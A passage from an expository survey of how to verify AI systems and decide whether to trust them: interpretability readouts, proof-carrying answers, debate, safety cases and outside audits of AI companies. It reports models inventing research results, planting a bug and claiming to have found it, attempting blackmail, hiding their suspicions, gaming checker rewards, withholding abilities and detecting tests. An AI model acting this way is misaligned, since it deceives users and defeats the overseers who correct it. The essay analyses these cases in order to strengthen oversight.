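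Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to episodes from Anthropic's safety audits. In one, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's published report on testing the model), an auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described research progress that it had made up. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, so the model had apparently taken them for an attempt to manipulate it, but it didn't tell the user. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared when it changed course, and "fake" appeared before its own text contained any word suggesting deception.

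Such readouts give an auditor good reason to look more closely at a transcript, but they are harder to use as a verdict because someone has to interpret the words. "Fake" referred to the search results in the first episode and to the model's own invention in the second. In a staged blackmail scenario, it apparently referred to the scenario itself. Removing this and related concepts led the model to attempt blackmail in some runs, which it otherwise never did.

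A readout that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that does. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised bad habit might run automatically, without passing through the representations the lens reads. Similarly, Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that if a model misbehaves only when it adopts a certain persona, a probe may find nothing while that persona is inactive.

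### Explanations shown to users

Many systems explain their answers, but an explanation is another output, and a model can shape it to please a tester as easily as it can shape the answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of options, then made it begin a reply by choosing the one it had rejected. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for that option, while the lens showed a strong "BUT" that never appeared in the reply. A user who read only the argument would have been wrong about which option the model preferred.

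The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is more useful. A language model that read this reasoning was the best of the four lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried on their trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favoured this detector because they had kept only answers whose reasoning revealed the concealed belief. Natarajan and colleagues cite research in which models reached conclusions by steps they did not write down, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that developers have several times accidentally put pressure on written reasoning during training. Written reasoning is worth reading and may be true, but it needs support from other evidence.

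An explanation that software computes from a model's activity is a better candidate for inside evidence, if it passes a causal check. For example, the fracture program might shade the part of an X-ray that supposedly led to its answer. The radiologist can cover that part and run the program again, then do the same with an unshaded part of equal size. If the answer changes only when the shaded part is covered, she has some evidence of what the program relied on. If it changes in neither case, she has learned little from the shading about why the program found a fracture, however convincing it looked.

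## The view that a system should prove its answers

Some computer scientists propose that a learned system provide a proof with each answer, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation but not with a valid proof. The proof is in a form that a simple program can check, so the user has to trust only that program, which rejects wrong answers regardless of how the system produced them.

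Suppose someone asks a system for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 60, the largest whole number that divides both. The system answers 4 and adds that

4 = 2 × 212 − 7 × 60.

The checker confirms that 4 divides both 212 and 60 and that 2 × 212 − 7 × 60 = 4. Any number that divides both 212 and 60 must also divide 2 × 212 − 7 × 60, so no common divisor is larger than 4. The check takes a few steps of arithmetic and works just as well if the system guessed the answer.

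The checker rejects any wrong answer. If the system answers 12, the checker finds that 12 does not divide 212. If the system answers 2, it has to write 2 as a multiple of 212 plus a multiple of 60, which is impossible because every such sum is a multiple of 4.

### Interactive proofs

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a written proof like this one to a proof in a book, which a reader can check but cannot question. In the 1980s, computer scientists defined a more general kind of proof that allows questions. A prover, with unlimited computing power, makes a claim. A verifier, which has to work quickly but can make random choices, questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the two properties that make this an interactive proof:

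- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover almost always gets the verifier to accept it.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier almost always rejects it, whatever the prover does.

For example, a waiter claims that two wines are different, but his customer can't taste it. She tosses a coin in secret to choose one, pours him a glass and asks which it is, and repeats this 20 times. If the wines are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of being right every time is about one in a million. If they differ and he can taste it, he is always right. Twenty correct answers therefore give her good evidence for something she can't perceive, which is what people need from a system that is better than they are.

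A weak verifier can check much more if it can ask questions. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take far too long.

The wine test detects a false claim about 99.9999% of the time against any waiter, while a red team's detection rate varies. Soundness also holds against a model that recognises the check, because recognising it doesn't help the model prove something false.

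### Checking a model that someone else trained

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to whole models. A customer pays a company to collect data and train a model, and wants to know whether the model is any good. A held-out test is enough to measure the error rate, but it is harder to tell whether a rate of 15% is close to the best that this kind of model can achieve. The customer might need as much data to find that out alone as to train a model.

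The company can supply a proof instead. Suppose its model diagnoses a disease in anyone whose blood marker is 50 or higher. The model is wrong about 15% of people, because 7.5% are ill with a marker below 50 and 7.5% are healthy with a marker of 50 or more. A lower cutoff would still misdiagnose all those healthy people, and a higher one would still miss all those ill people. So every cutoff is wrong about at least 7.5% of people, and the company's model makes at most twice as many errors as a model with the best cutoff. The customer only has to check the two shares on a modest sample, without searching for a better cutoff.

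Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models with many cutoffs, each for its own range of inputs. The company states a pair of shares for each cutoff, and the customer tests whether the data as a whole fit these figures, which takes fewer cases than estimating every share separately. Training a model with d cutoffs takes a number of cases roughly proportional to d, while verifying it takes roughly in proportion to √d. Verification guarantees that the model's error is at most twice the best possible, plus a small margin.

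In another of their protocols, the company labels inputs that the customer has chosen but cannot label. The customer arranges the requests so that it already knows some of the answers. The company can't tell which ones, so it is likely to be caught if it invents labels.

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja, 2022) proves that verification needs at least on the order of √d cases, where d now measures the complexity of a whole class of models. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which verification takes about as much data as learning. Their efficient protocols are for structured models such as cutoffs and decision trees, which are much simpler than the models behind chatbots.

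### Models that prove each answer

A model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about the question a user has just asked. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models to prove each answer to a fixed checker. On a random input, such a "self-proving" model has a high chance of giving a correct answer and a proof that the checker accepts. Soundness depends only on the checker, which is unlikely to accept a wrong answer on any input from any model, including one that an attacker has substituted.

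Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to find greatest common divisors and prove its answers. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) shows why the proof is useful. In that study, transformers trained to give only the answer learned to recognise divisors one at a time. A model that has not yet learned about 7 would tend to answer 2 for the numbers 28 and 42, whose greatest common divisor is 14. A checker that required an equation showing multiples of the two numbers that add up to the answer would reject 2, because no such multiples exist. This problem doesn't require a neural network, since Euclid's method finds both the divisor and the equation. The experiment by Amit and colleagues shows only that a network can learn to produce proofs along with answers.

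A developer can train such a model on accepted proofs, or reward it whenever the checker accepts one. If the model often fails to produce a valid proof, it is less useful but no more dangerous, because the user can discard unproven answers.

Rewards from a checker can be misleading, though. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker tries to prove that a program meets a written specification. The model's reward rose quickly over about 200,000 calls to the checker. But programs that ran without passing the proof earned partial credit, so the increase did not show that more programs were correct.

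### When the checker is a model or a person

Most answers to the questions people ask chatbots can't be formally proved. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way around this called debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. If one model claims that a 300-page contract contains no penalty clause and the other points to one on page 187, the judge only has to read that clause. Supporters hope that exposing a lie is generally easier than defending one, so that a judge can settle questions that would take her too long to work through alone. Debate works for the contract because the disputed passage is short and the judge can understand it. If the clause is ambiguous, she has to weigh the models' arguments, and models can learn to mislead human judges.

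Researchers have also tried training the checker. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), a prover network learns to convince a verifier network, which learns to decide correctly regardless of what the prover sends. Early in training, the verifier may ignore the prover's messages. The researchers therefore first trained the prover to solve the problem, so that its messages would be useful, and then updated the verifier several times for each prover update. Once the verifier's accuracy passed a set level, such as 90%, they updated the prover more often, which helped make a nearly robust verifier fully robust.

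*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses learned verifiers, where earlier work relied on handmade ones. This could extend interactive proofs to tasks for which nobody knows how to write a checker. But unless someone can prove that a learned verifier is sound, researchers have to estimate how often it accepts a false claim. To do that, they have to return to validation and red-teaming, this time of the verifier.

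*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) shows how a learned verifier can go wrong. It has a model mark its own answers against a checklist, then trains the model on those marks. The marks can rise because the answers improve or because the marking becomes more lenient. To prevent lenient marking, the method averages several verdicts, keeps training the verifier on examples with known labels and penalises it for approving items that fail.

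*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives examples of incoherent feedback from a verifier without special training. In one, the correct answer to a counting problem was 48 and the proposed answer was 54. The verifier marked 54 incorrect but endorsed it in its written comments. A score based only on verdicts would count this as a success, though a student or model that followed the comments would learn the wrong answer.

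A human checker may make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, and develops a theory for human reviewers who don't. As with repeated tests, extra rounds of review add little if the reviewer brings the same misconception to each one.

### Proving that a stated model got a stated score

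Cryptographers use proofs more modestly, to stop a supplier from testing one model and selling another. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. Finding different weights with the same code would take an impractical amount of computing. The supplier then runs the test and proves that the model with this code gave these outputs. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights to the customer. The supplier can later prove in the same way that each answer it sells comes from the tested model.

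In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020) apply cryptography to fairness tests. Their method lets a tester certify a model's fairness without seeing inside the model, and keeps the sensitive data of both tester and developer hidden. They analyse the case where only the tester has the test data and the case where the developer knows it in advance.

Most such systems offer weaker soundness than the wine test. *State of the Art Report* calls them "argument systems", which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. That is acceptable in practice, since online banking depends on similar assumptions. The computation required is a greater obstacle. Goldwasser and colleagues note that methods general enough to verify any computation are often impractical.

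They also point out that a proof of correct computation doesn't show that a model is good. The supplier may have trained it on skewed data, or the training may have gone badly even though every step was computed correctly. A supplier that trained its model on the test questions can produce a valid proof of the inflated score. A model with a hidden backdoor can also have a valid proof, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test. The proof is still useful because it prevents a supplier from substituting models or inventing results, but the score is only as meaningful as the test.

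### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

This view should suit mathematics better than any other subject, and OpenAI gave it a large practical test in August 2026. The company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a proof of each result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks an unproven step in Lean.

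On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

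The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. It also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit. Lean rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, so a reader of a formalised proof doesn't have to rely on someone noticing the error.

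When a result has no Lean proof, mathematicians have to read the argument themselves. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the results that haven't been formalised, which are the majority. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If an expert can't follow an argument, the fact that no one has found an error in it is weak evidence that it is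 right.

A model's proof needs to be checked even when the model is confident in it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five were likely to be correct, but one that had previously inspired confidence was wrong.

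A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the code often imposes stricter conditions than the paper on how quickly certain functions change. The computer therefore checked a different argument from the one in the paper.

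Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, people can trust that the problem is solved even if they don't yet trust the paper, but anyone who builds on an intermediate step from the paper should first check it in the code.

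In late October, OpenAI claimed another major result, on the theory behind much of particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders have only the company's word and the committee's judgement. These are ordinary reasons for trust and may be good ones, but a checkable proof is supposed to make them unnecessary.

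### What a proof requires

To prove an answer, someone first has to write down exactly what makes it correct. This takes one line for a greatest common divisor, but nobody can write such a definition for a fracture on an X-ray. A proof could show that a program for detecting fractures carried out its calculation correctly, but the calculation may still give the wrong diagnosis.

The specification also has to match what the user wants. Suppose a programmer asks for software that sorts patients by age, but specifies only that the output be in order. A program that deletes every patient from the list meets this specification, because an empty list is in order. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same patients as the input. A model trained to satisfy the checker may find such gaps. A person still has to read the specification, though it is usually much shorter than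 the program or proof.

Checking also has to take a reasonable amount of time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find a solution for Navier–Stokes and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. The check added a modest amount of time, but most of the October results were still released without one.

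Some everyday tasks meet all three conditions, and others have a part that does:

| Task | What a checker can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up a hospital rota | Every shift is covered and nobody works two at once | Whether staff will think it fair |
| Writing a piece of software | The program meets its specification | Whether the specification is what users need |
| Summarising a contract | Each quotation appears in the contract | Whether the summary left out something important |
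| Reading an X-ray | A stated model produced the answer | Whether the bone is broken |

These checks take little work in the first and third rows, and a hospital or law firm could use them without deciding whether to trust the model in general. Software takes more work because somebody has to write the specification. That work is easiest to justify for components that many people use or whose failure would be very expensive.

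Even a perfect checker can't prevent a model from hiding its abilities by not producing a proof it could have found. The user will see only an unanswered question. A proof of one property also doesn't rule out other kinds of harm. A program can sort patients correctly and also send their records to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it and the checker covers everything the program does.

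## The view that trust belongs to people and institutions

When nobody can prove an answer, someone still has to decide whether to use it, and someone may be held responsible for the result. Some philosophers think trust belongs with those people. In their view, a hospital can rely on the fracture program as a tool, but it places its trust in the company that built the program and the people who checked it.

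### Reliance without trust

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) examines whether AI fits three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting, on good grounds, that they will do what you need. The affective account adds that they must be moved by some feeling towards you, such as goodwill, and the normative account adds that they can be held responsible for what they do. AI systems have no feelings and cannot bear responsibility, so they fail the last two. They satisfy the rational account, but Ryan argues that it describes a form of reliance, not trust.

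The difference is clearest after a failure. Someone whose alarm clock doesn't ring is annoyed, but a friend who promised to wake him and forgot has let him down and owes him an apology. Neither a clock nor a fracture program can make a promise. Ryan worries that calling a machine trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. A hospital that blames "the AI" for a missed fracture is blaming something that can't pay damages or lose a licence. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, in *Before and beyond trust*, also consider trust the wrong basis for the public's relationship with medical AI. Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, argues that trust has a specific function that is absent between people and AI.

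*Keep Trusting* answers that trust in AI and trust between people share a conceptual core but are distinct, so a person can trust a machine without thinking it has feelings or duties. Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust requires neither.

A stronger reply is that a well-meaning developer can still sell unreliable software. Suppose the developer is honest, well insured and sorry about every mistake. The radiologist still has to know how often the program misses a fracture, and she can't learn that from the developer's character. If her trust in the developer is warranted, that is partly because the developer has tested the program properly. So even if she places her trust in the developer rather than the program, evidence about the program is still needed.

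Ryan is still right that obligations matter. A supplier that has to pay for missed fractures has a reason to look for them after the sale, which a test record can't give it. But that reason is weak if nobody is likely to discover the misses, or if the supplier controls the only evidence of them.

### From evidence to a decision

An institution can divide a decision among several people. One group gathers evidence and argues from it, another looks for flaws in the argument, and a named official accepts or rejects it. Engineers call the written argument a safety case. British regulators made wide use of safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore platforms show the regulator why each platform was safe, not just that they had followed the rules.

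A short safety case for the fracture program might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The program can clear adult wrist X-rays at hospital B without a second reading, because it misses fewer than one broken wrist in 100 |
| Evidence | In a test on the hospital's own recent X-rays, it flagged all 300 broken wrists |
| Argument | By the rule of three, 300 broken wrists without a miss support a rate below 1 in 100, if future patients resemble those in the test |
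| When it lapses | The supplier updates the program, the hospital buys a new scanner, doctors use the program on children, or monthly spot checks find too many misses |

Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge it. She might ask how the hospital knew that those 300 wrists were broken. If radiologists identified them from the X-rays, the test contains no fractures that radiologists overlook, and the program may overlook those too. The claim therefore doesn't follow, even though the arithmetic is correct. The hospital could repair the argument by including patients whose fractures were found only later.

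The official should set the acceptable miss rate before seeing the results, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that one in 50 was good enough. The lapse conditions matter because, without them, an approval tends to stay in force after the approved version of the program has been replaced.

A safety case can also fail because the people writing it already assume the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger.

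AI companies now write arguments of this kind and sometimes let outsiders review them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material. METR later updated its review but kept the original public and told readers to prefer the original, because it addressed the report as METR had received it.

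Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside evaluations around testing such claims. Apollo, which tests models for covert disobedience, is examining four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Some of these claims matter more than others, because if models can subvert controls without detectable reasoning, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence.

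### Checks that fail together

A safety case often cites several checks, and readers may assume each one adds a lot of assurance. If three checks each catch 90% of flawed systems and fail independently, only one flawed system in 1,000 passes all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 50 of every 1,000 flawed systems have a kind of flaw that none of the checks can detect, for example because those systems recognise all three as tests. Each check still catches 900 of the 1,000. It misses those 50 and, by chance, another 50. If c is the share of flaws that no check can catch, and m is a check's chance of missing any other flaw, the share that gets past k checks is

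c + (1 − c) × m<sup>k</sup>.

With c = 0.05 and m = 50/950, about 50 in 1,000 flawed systems pass all three checks, 50 times as many as if the checks were independent. If 10% of all systems are flawed and sound ones always pass, a system that passes the first check has a 1.1% chance of being flawed. Passing the other two lowers that chance only to about 0.55%, whereas independent checks would have lowered it to 0.01%.

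More checks of the same kind cannot reduce the 50 flaws that the existing three can't detect, but a different kind of check that caught 60% of them would leave 20. An institution with money for a fourth check should therefore look for one that misses different flaws, even if it is worse on average.

This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because evaluators from different organisations may use the same test questions, get their transcripts from the same company, or use the same AI model to read them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse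 judgement than human researchers. A second team using the same agents could easily miss the same things.

### What an auditor is allowed to see

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. Each supports a different conclusion when the auditor finds nothing wrong:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What a clean result supports |
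|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | The system did not fail on these inputs |
| White-box | Read weights and internal activity, mount stronger attacks, retrain the model | The flaw did not appear even when the auditor tried to bring it out from inside |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | The company's account matches its records, and the tests covered the weak points those records reveal |

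An auditor needs white-box access to use linear probes and to run the training-based capability tests that Hubinger considers harder to game. Outside-the-box access lets the auditor follow up on the company's own findings. If internal tests found a problem in March, the auditor can check whether it is still there in June, which they might not otherwise think to do. The two kinds of access work best together, since documents may describe a different version of the model from the one on sale.

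*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because this gives concrete evidence about the particular system. That seems right. But the paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong when a system may recognise the audit or a supplier may substitute another model.

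Evaluators also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, access to information and the time allowed, and warn that evaluators often get little of any of them. The Hugging Face investigators initially had two days on site and eventually six. If a report mentions only "deep access", readers can't tell whether the evaluators had enough time to use it.

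Companies have reason to be cautious, since each outsider with access to a model's weights creates another way for someone to steal them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to give auditors deeper access with little security risk, such as letting them work on the company's premises and machines, as in the newest arrangements.

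*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish light audits from demanding ones. The lowest level covers a particular system over a limited period. The highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. If a company announced that it had passed an audit, people could then ask which level it had passed.

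### Who checks the checkers

An auditor with perfect access can still write a false report, and may have good reason to if the audited company pays for the audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, private firms audited the pollution of industrial plants, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to try a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

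The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterward, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

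Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. It does show that honest auditing was possible with the existing auditors, since many of the same firms worked under both systems. The repeated measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney and find out whether the first one lied, but a second auditor may be no better able than the first to tell whether a model has a hidden goal.

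The Volkswagen emissions case had a different cause. The official laboratories measured correctly, but software in the cars could detect the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, it did this using the steering wheel position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road.

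In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken with portable instruments on three diesel cars as they drove on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. In September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, the company admitted that its software detected emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them.

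As in the arithmetic above, more laboratory tests would have added nothing, because they all shared the cue that the software was built to detect. The road test was less precise but lacked the cue. Exposing the fraud also took a regulator that could keep cars off the market. The researchers needed nobody's permission, since anyone can rent a diesel car, but outsiders can't examine a model that an AI company uses only internally unless the company agrees.

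### The companies' pledges

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks companies to use several evaluation organisations. These organisations should have no other significant business with the companies, keep full editorial control and refuse payment that depends on their findings. On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

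The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a weakness early helps attackers, but a company could also use it to release a model before anyone hears about the problem.

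On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are still unusual. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

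Anthropic compares the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison holds for access but not for independence, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company and are allowed to explain the limits of their work publicly. Transluce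 has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects the company from gossip, but an employee's remark is often most useful when no document supports it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved, that no standards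 for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. He notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

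### How independent the evaluators are

These arrangements solve part of the payment problem, by the standards of the Gujarat experiment. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations. The two companies already run a joint business group. In their open letter, the evaluators ask companies to avoid this sort of tie.

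Companies still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that takes no fee can still fear losing access. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, though these would have been useful to a customer choosing between two companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for disclosure in future.

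Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the evaluators' backgrounds. He notes that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from the effective altruism movement, and that the same people sit on several boards. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties are a reason to expect shared blind spots. For instance, every evaluator might look for scheming models while none studies how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. The ties don't make a finding false, though, and few people without a background in the field could do the work.

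The best evidence in the evaluators' favour is that they find problems. In two separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, working with Redwood Research on the second. It found new vulnerabilities at both companies and published summaries. An evaluator that only wanted to please its hosts probably wouldn't have done this, though outsiders can't tell what METR missed or left out.

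### What the law can compel

A company can end a voluntary arrangement, so the law matters most when relations between a company and its evaluators go bad. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The Act doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, so a company can comply by reporting that outsiders played little part. California can also go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but usually only after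 harm has occurred.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this if other information is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or if it suspects a risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses.

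| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | The company | Close to an employee's | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | The company | Selected models, records and staff | Varies by assessor |
| White House Accord | The company | No enforceable right | No enforceable duty |
| California's 2025 Act | The company, if it uses one | No right for evaluators | The developer reports how far outsiders took part |
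| EU AI Act | The Commission | Compulsory on request | No duty to publish the evaluation |

The EU's code of practice for these models also calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't define "appropriate". The Commission's powers come closest to those the regulator had in Gujarat, since the company neither picks the evaluator nor decides whether to grant access. But the public may never see the result, and the Commission still needs experts who can tell a sound model from one that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

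## How trust is measured, and whether it follows what systems deserve

An audit of a model does little for its users unless they trust the model more after a good result and less after a bad one. To find out whether people respond this way, researchers can ask them how much they trust a system or watch how they use it. What people say often differs from what they do, and neither shows by itself that their trust is warranted.

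### Asking people

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a 12-item trust questionnaire that many later ones build on. Its items cover topics such as deceit, reliability and integrity. Miller says they were the first to derive such a scale from data. Its wording suits automation such as autopilots, and other researchers have since written versions for explainable AI and for systems that learn from data.

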